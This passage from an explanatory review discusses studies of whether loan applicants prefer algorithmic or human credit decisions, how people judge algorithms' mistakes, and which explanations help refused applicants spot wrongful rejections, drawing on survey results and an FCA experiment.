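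Bambauer and Risch surveyed 3,971 Americans for *Worse Than Human?* and reached a different conclusion. Each participant imagined one of four situations. About a quarter imagined applying for a $20,000 loan to buy a car they needed, when their credit history was imperfect but they believed they should qualify. The bank randomly assigned the application to an employee or an algorithm, and the applicant could switch. Of these applicants, 58.4% ended up with the algorithm.

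Participants first read what the interest rate would be, which was either 4% with both the algorithm and the employee, or 3% with the algorithm and 5% with the employee, a difference of about $400 in the first year. The decision took either the same time with both, or two hours with the algorithm and five days with the employee. Participants also read that each decision-maker was fairly accurate, fairly inaccurate or of unknown accuracy. The other scenarios, about a traffic fine, a drug trial and a gift card, varied in the same way. The table gives the share who chose the algorithm across all four scenarios.

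| | Same speed | Algorithm faster |
|---|---|---|
| same price | 38% | 47% |
| algorithm cheaper | 57% | 66% |

The four figures average 52%, the same as the share of all participants who chose the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch consider this level of acceptance surprising, but it depends on the offers they designed. The algorithm was cheaper than the human for half of the participants and cost the same for the rest. It was also faster for half and equally fast for the rest. If some participants had been offered a cheaper or faster human, the overall share choosing the algorithm would probably have been lower.

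When price and speed were equal and participants knew nothing about accuracy, 65% chose the human across the four scenarios combined. This preference was probably weaker for the loan, because participants chose the algorithm more often in that scenario than on average.

The two studies are compatible. Xu and Qi found that customers like human officers better, while Bambauer and Risch found that many people will give up a mild preference like this for a lower price or a faster answer. A customer can consider a loan officer more humane and still choose the algorithm to save $400.

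Some participants accepted a less accurate decision-maker for a better price. When they read that humans were accurate and algorithms were not, 17% chose the algorithm at the same price and 34% chose it when it was cheaper. This choice can be reasonable, because applicants want approval and may not want accuracy. Someone who doubts that they qualify could be better off with a less accurate decision-maker, at least if they can afford the repayments.

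People also tended to stay where the bank had put them. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, and 58% of those who started with a human kept the human. A lender that sends everyone to an algorithm may therefore hear few objections, even from people who would have chosen a human if asked first.

These choices were imaginary, and the participants were online workers who earned 50 cents for the survey. Attitudes can change when something real is at stake, as an incident during the research shows. The survey software withheld payment from people who failed an attention check, and more than twenty of them begged the researchers to overrule it. Their situation was closer to a refused applicant's than anything in the survey itself, because none of them had chosen to be judged by software and they had already lost their payment.

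Applicants can also take their business elsewhere. In an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, people divided money between two bankers, one of whom used an algorithm to approve loans. They moved money away from bankers whose algorithms used data that could reveal a person's sex or ethnicity, such as a postcode. Bambauer and Risch's participants, however, did not care whether the decision-maker could see private information, such as whether they paid their bills on time. People may accept an intrusive algorithm more readily than one that seems unfair. But the people dividing the money were not applying for loans themselves, so the experiment does not show that an applicant would turn down a loan on principle.

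### The same mistakes under two names

People might prefer a human because they expect an algorithm to make worse decisions. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, removed this reason by giving the human and the algorithm the same record. Their 179 American participants each judged ten assessments of loan applicants. About half believed a credit analyst had made the assessments, and the rest believed a statistical model had.

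For each applicant, participants read a short profile and the predicted chance of repayment, and guessed whether the prediction was right. They then learned whether the applicant had repaid, and rated the prediction. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, and all four gave a low chance of repayment to someone who repaid. These mistakes affected two men and two women in one version, and four women in the other.

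Participants rated the model's predictions lower than the analyst's, on average by 0.33 standard deviations for fairness and 0.27 for accuracy. The gap was 0.53 on whether their own bank should employ the assessor. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical participant who saw the model gave a lower rating on this question than about 70% of those who saw the analyst.

They also found the model harder to understand, by 0.41 standard deviations, although both groups had exactly the same information. This complicates Xu and Qi's finding about transparency, because customers' feeling that they understand an algorithm may be a result of accepting it as well as a reason to accept it.

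The two groups' ratings were nearly the same until the first mistake and diverged after it. This fits the work of Dietvorst and colleagues on how quickly people lose confidence in an algorithm that errs. In written comments, 11 participants praised the analyst and only two praised the model. One participant who saw the model asked, "Why let models take our jobs?"

Mok and colleagues also conclude that people punish a model more than a human for biased mistakes. After the first mistake, the gap between model and analyst was statistically significant among participants who saw the biased version but not among the others. However, they do not report a test of whether the two gaps differed, and each of the four groups had only about 45 people. They also seem to have measured the change after a single mistake, when participants could hardly have recognised a pattern.

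Yalcin and colleagues found that refused customers disliked the human and the model about equally, whereas these participants judged the model more harshly. One possible reason is that they were judging other people's applications, so their own self-esteem was not at stake. They also learned that the borrowers had repaid, whereas a refused applicant never gets such proof that the decision was wrong. Applicants who are wrongly refused may therefore not form the bad impression of the model that observers of its mistakes do.

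### Four explanations and five decisions

Bambauer and Risch argue in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* that banks might do better to disclose an algorithm's benefits and drawbacks than to explain how it works, which the average person may not be able to follow. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what went wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested which explanations help with this. Most of the team worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator.

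They recruited 8,860 British adults online. Each took the place of five invented applicants for a credit card, read the lender's decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They earned money for every correct answer. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- A list of all the data available to the algorithm, such as income, late payments and the share of the credit limit in use. It gave the source of each figure and the average for past applicants, but did not show which data mattered.
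- A list of only the facts that the algorithm had used, with the importance of each and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- The same list of facts used, with averages and sources added.
- The third explanation plus the exact rule, such as "accept if the applicant has no debt collection accounts and no late payments".

Two of the five decisions, an approval and a refusal, were right. The other three were wrongful rejections. In the first, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, the algorithm based its decision solely on a debt collection account, leaving out everything in the applicant's favour, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, such as an income of £280,000.

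The table gives the share of participants who judged each decision correctly, followed by their average score and two of their opinions.

| | All available data | Facts used | Facts used, averages and sources | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| refusal: wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| refusal: too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
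| refusal: relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| **average** | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| thought the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged less accurately. People shown the rule, one of four explanations, were the most satisfied with the amount of information and the least accurate. A lender that chose an explanation by asking customers which one told them enough would have chosen the one that led to the least accurate judgments.

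The list of available data helped people most when the algorithm's logic was flawed. For spotting wrong data, it was about 2 percentage points worse than the second and third explanations and no different from the explanation with the rule. Everyone received some explanation, so these results do not show whether any of the four is better than none.

### Why more detail made people less critical

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons, which their experiment could not test directly. A false entry may be easier to notice in a short list, which would explain the small advantage of the shorter lists on wrong data. And people who see how an algorithm reached its decision may check whether it followed its own logic instead of asking whether the logic makes sense. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation lowered the share who challenged the overweighted debt account by 12 percentage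 points, which fits the second idea well.

The layout may also have contributed. In the list of available data, a participant could see an income of £280,000 beside an average of £43,166. The other explanations left out facts the algorithm had not used, so the strongest argument for the applicant appeared only in the separate profile. If the layout was the reason, a lender could keep the short list of facts used and add a second list headed "information we did not consider".

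Participants generally understood the more detailed explanations. When the researchers asked which fact most influenced the algorithm's decision, 67% of those with the data list answered correctly, compared with 83% to 85% in the other groups. Many then seem to have accepted the algorithm's weighting of the facts. Similarly, Bauer and colleagues found that explanations shifted lay people's judgment of borrowers towards an AI's.

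Someone who accepted every approval and challenged every refusal, without reading any explanation, would have been right about four of the five decisions, or 80%. Only the group with the data list had a higher average, by 2 percentage points.

In that group, 94% accepted the correct refusal, so its members were not just more suspicious of refusals. But this refusal was easy to recognise as correct. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an applicant with four debt collection accounts, a late payment and a credit card balance at 96% of the limit. The experiment did not test a justified refusal of someone who looked fairly creditworthy, so it does not show how many hopeless complaints the data list might encourage.

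The best explanation for a lender's customers depends on which mistakes the lender makes. The list of facts used did 2 points better than the data list on wrong data, but 6 and 11 points worse on the two kinds of flawed logic, an average of 8.5 points worse. If the two kinds of flawed logic are equally common, the two explanations do equally well when wrong data causes 8.5 / (8.5 + 2), or about 81%, of wrongful rejections. Above that share, the list of facts used does better, which might be the case for a lender with a sound model and unreliable records. Most lenders probably don't know their own share, because they rarely find out which refusals were wrong.

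In the two cases of flawed logic, the "right" answer also depends on the researchers' opinion. They built a simple model from real credit files and then invented applicants whom it would probably misjudge. These applicants have no repayment records to check that opinion against, and a cautious lender might deliberately refuse someone with an income of £180,000 and a debt collection account. The case of wrong data does not have this problem, because participants could compare the algorithm's data with the applicant's profile.

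Real applicants have more at stake than the participants, who received a small payment for each correct answer. Applicants also know their own circumstances better than participants knew the invented profiles, which should help them notice a mistake. But they want the loan, so they may object to refusals that participants accepted. Challenging a real decision also takes time and requires a valid reason, while participants only had to click.

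### Would a human name on the letter help?

The letters in the experiment explained that the algorithm did not make decisions alone and that staff used it to find risky applications. When the researchers asked about the algorithm's role, only 46% of participants who saw the data list chose the right description, as did 34% of those who also saw the rule. Many participants evidently overlooked the statement that staff were involved or did not believe it.

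Customers may follow an algorithm's advice more closely when they know that a person had the final say. In a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) gave customers money to invest in personal loans. Customers followed advice more closely when a banker had reviewed the AI's recommendation and could change it than when the advice came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. A further online experiment suggested that a human's involvement made people feel more comfortable with the advice. Customers apparently did not follow it more closely because they thought the banker had improved it.

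The result may not carry over to applicants. According to an early report of the research in efl insights, the AI estimated the risk that other people would default on their loans, so the bank's customers were acting as lenders. They could ignore the advice, and they benefited when it was good. A refused applicant cannot ignore the decision, and may want the loan even when the lender is right to refuse it. Yalcin and colleagues found that having an employee merely monitor an algorithm hardly improves customers' reactions to an approval, but this may not apply to a banker with the final say, who does more than monitor.

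If a human's involvement reassured refused applicants in the same way, it could harm them. Someone refused because of a debt owed by another person with the same name might accept the decision more readily if a loan officer signed the letter, even if the officer never opened the file.
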